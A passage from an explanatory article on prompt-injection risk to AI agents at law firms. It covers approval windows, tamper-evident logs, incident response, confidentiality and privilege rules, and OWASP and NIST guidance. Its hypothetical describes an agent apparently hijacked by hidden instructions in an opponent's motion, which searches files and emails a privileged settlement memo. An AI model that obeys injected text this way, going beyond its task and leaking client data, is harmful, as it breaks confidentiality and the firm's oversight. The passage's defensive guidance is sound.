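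Approval can't stop a leak through an image in an answer, because the browser requests the image while displaying the answer and no approval window opens. An approval window could itself cause such a leak if it loaded the remote images in a draft email, so it should show drafts as plain text.

### A log that can reconstruct an incident

When someone finds a strange email in the sent folder, the firm has to work out who asked for it, what the agent had read and who approved it. Ordinary software has to log these events as they happen, because the model's own explanation can't replace a record, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

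Suppose the associate asked only for a note on the motion, but the email went out with the settlement memo attached. A sufficient log might look like this.

| Time | Identity | Event | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Associate | Request | Exact wording, matter number |
| 10:02 | Agent's account | Fetched the motion | Record number, version, hash, who filed it |
| 10:03 | Agent's account | Searched the matter files | Search terms, passages returned, permissions in force |
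| 10:04 | Agent's account | Proposed an email | Recipients, full text, attachments and their sources |
| 10:06 | Associate | Approved it | What the window displayed, hash of the approved draft |
| 10:06 | Agent's account | Sent it | Parameters executed, mail system's message number |

The search at 10:03 needs explaining because the request didn't call for the firm's own files. The agent had just read the motion, so the motion may have triggered the search, but the timing doesn't prove it. The firm can check this as it would for a poisoned passage, by rerunning the task in a test account with and without the motion.

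The log should also keep the model's answer unedited. If the product removes a suspicious web address before storing the conversation, the firm may lose its only record of the leaked data.

NIST wants an audit trail that the agent can't alter and that reveals tampering, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. One common method is to store with each entry a hash of that entry and the previous hash:

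hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If each log entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, and someone changes the search terms recorded at 10:03, the hashes of that entry and every later one no longer match. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate them all, so the software should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor anyone using its credentials can reach.

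Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also recommends using the receiving system's records. Such records would have shown the blind copies sent by the fake Postmark connector. Parnes, an executive at a security company, cites incidents that went unnoticed or unreported for 72 and 84 days. A firm that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the entries from the start of both incidents.

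These logs contain privileged text from many matters, so each matter's ethical wall has to cover its logs too. An opponent may also request them in discovery.

### The first hours after a hijack

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* groups them under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers agents that depart from their instructions on their own, but not actions caused by prompt injection. A law firm whose agent followed instructions in an opponent's text would therefore start from its ordinary security breach plan and adapt it.

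The firm first revokes the agent's tokens for every connector, including those that seem uninvolved. It also cancels scheduled tasks and any emails waiting in a delay queue. It should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deleting it may erase the conversation and its logs.

Next, the firm preserves the hostile document in its original format, the conversation, and the records held by the document store, mail system and AI supplier. Suppliers often delete logs automatically, so the firm should ask them in writing to stop.

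To find the affected matters, the firm searches the logs for every session that retrieved the motion. It then looks for sessions that used anything those sessions saved, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. Suppose three sessions read the motion and saved two summaries, and five later sessions read the summaries. The firm then has eight sessions to review, possibly in more than one matter.

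The firm can then remove the poisoned text from the search index, drafts and saved memories, while keeping the original as evidence. It should replay the attack in a test account before the agent resumes work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also lists confirming containment as a step before agents restart.

Notification comes last in this order, but the firm should start it before the clean-up is finished. As soon as the firm knows about the disclosure, it should ask an unintended recipient to stop reading and delete the material. It also has to consider whether to notify the client, its insurer, any court whose order protected the documents, and regulators. Under UK data protection law, for instance, a firm must report a notifiable breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. In the United States, ABA Formal Opinion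 483 (2018) says lawyers must tell current clients about a breach that involves their material confidential information.

### The rules on confidentiality and privilege

The Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA) bind a lawyer only in the form her state has adopted. Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised or inadvertent disclosure of client information. The official comment says that a disclosure doesn't breach Rule 1.6(c) if the lawyer made such efforts. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how sensitive the information is and what further safeguards would cost.

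ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and covers competence, confidentiality, informed consent, supervision and fees. According to Mondaq, it concerns what lawyers put into these tools. It gives much less guidance on agents that send something out.

Under Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document relating to her client's case and knows, or reasonably should know, that it was sent inadvertently must promptly notify the sender. The rule doesn't cover whether she must return it, and it doesn't bind a stranger or a litigant without a lawyer.

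Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure in a federal proceeding, or to a federal agency, does not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can order in advance that disclosures connected with the case do not waive either protection. A litigation team that uses agents has good reason to ask for such an order.

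The choice of product can also affect confidentiality. Mondaq describes *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant did his own legal research with the consumer version of Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff held in February 2026 that neither privilege nor work-product protection covered the conversations, partly because the privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another federal court protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT materials. A third court, in *Morgan v. V2X*, restricted uploading confidential discovery material to consumer AI tools. A firm should check the protective order before it gives an agent documents produced by the opponent.

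In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential and makes supervisors accountable for work done through others. Under Civil Procedure Rule 31.20, if a party inadvertently lets an opponent inspect a privileged document, the opponent may use it only with the court's permission.

Smith (2026) gives more specific English advice in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, a solicitor's article with no regulatory force. He tells lawyers to check the underlying documents, and assess who wrote them, before relying on an AI summary of third-party material. He thinks the risk in disclosure is easy to overstate, because most of the documents predate the dispute and the people who wrote them had no reason to address a reviewer's software. Material written once litigation is expected deserves more suspicion.

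### How might a court judge an agent's mistake?

How legal and professional rules apply to these agents is mostly a matter of inference. LLRX expects courts and disciplinary bodies to apply the supervision rules for human assistants to agents, but it cites no decision about a hijacked agent. Mondaq found no authority on whether creating a public link to an AI conversation waives privilege, a question similar to whether privilege is waived when an agent creates a sharing link.

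LLRX also writes that the duty of confidentiality "focuses on the result, not the mechanism". This reads Rule 1.6(c) too strictly, because compliance depends on the lawyer's efforts. LLRX's list of likely questions is more convincing, such as whether the lawyer limited the agent's authority, monitored it and responded properly afterwards.

Suppose the agent emails the settlement memo to opposing counsel in a federal case. A court would probably call the disclosure inadvertent, because nobody at the firm meant to send the memo. The dispute would then be over whether the firm took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. The firm would have a good case if it had used a recipient list, limited the agent's access to one matter and required approval in a window that displayed attachments. Given the public warnings since 2025, its case would be weak if it had let the agent read everything and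 send email without approval. The approval log could help the firm if it showed careful supervision, or the other side if it showed 200 approvals in an hour.

If the opponent had planted the instruction, the firm's position should be stronger. Rules against dishonesty would apply to an opposing lawyer, and a judge is unlikely to let a party benefit from its own trick. A closer English precedent is *Guinness Peat v Fitzroy Robinson* (1987), where the Court of Appeal recognised that a court may intervene if a party obtained inspection of a privileged document by fraud. Courts have not tested whether a hidden instruction to an agent counts as fraud of that kind.

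A ruling that preserves privilege keeps the memo out of evidence, but the opponent may still remember the client's lowest figure.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications puts goal hijacking first. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list also includes poisoned memory, supply chain vulnerabilities and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. That last risk covers the approval problem. Aikido describes the list's central principle as "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs. A summarising agent should therefore have no tool for sending email, even if the associate using it may send email herself.

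NIST's latest advice, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), sets out ten tenets. Biometric Update reports that they call for a separate identity for each agent, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and human involvement when the stakes are higher. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it has not yet published its practice guide. It finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026). This guidance isn't specific to law firms, but it gives them a recognised basis for questioning suppliers.

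The following demonstrations would add to the earlier tests of recipients, matter boundaries, outlets and revocation.

| Question for the supplier | What would count as proof |
|---|---|
| Does approval cover the exact action? | The software asks again after someone changes an attachment on an approved email |
| Can the firm reconstruct a session? | An export from a test matter lets an outsider identify every document read and every call made |
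| Can the agent alter its own log? | An attempted deletion with the agent's credentials fails and appears in the log |
| How long do records last? | The supplier retrieves a complete session from six months ago |
| Who hears about an incident, and when? | A contractual deadline and the result of a recent drill |
| Can an update weaken approval? | The firm's setting survives a change to the supplier's default |

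Smith reports that the providers he spoke to treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but accept that no system can certify a document free of prompt injection. If a provider does guarantee this, the firm should ask whether the provider will accept contractual liability for any injections it misses.
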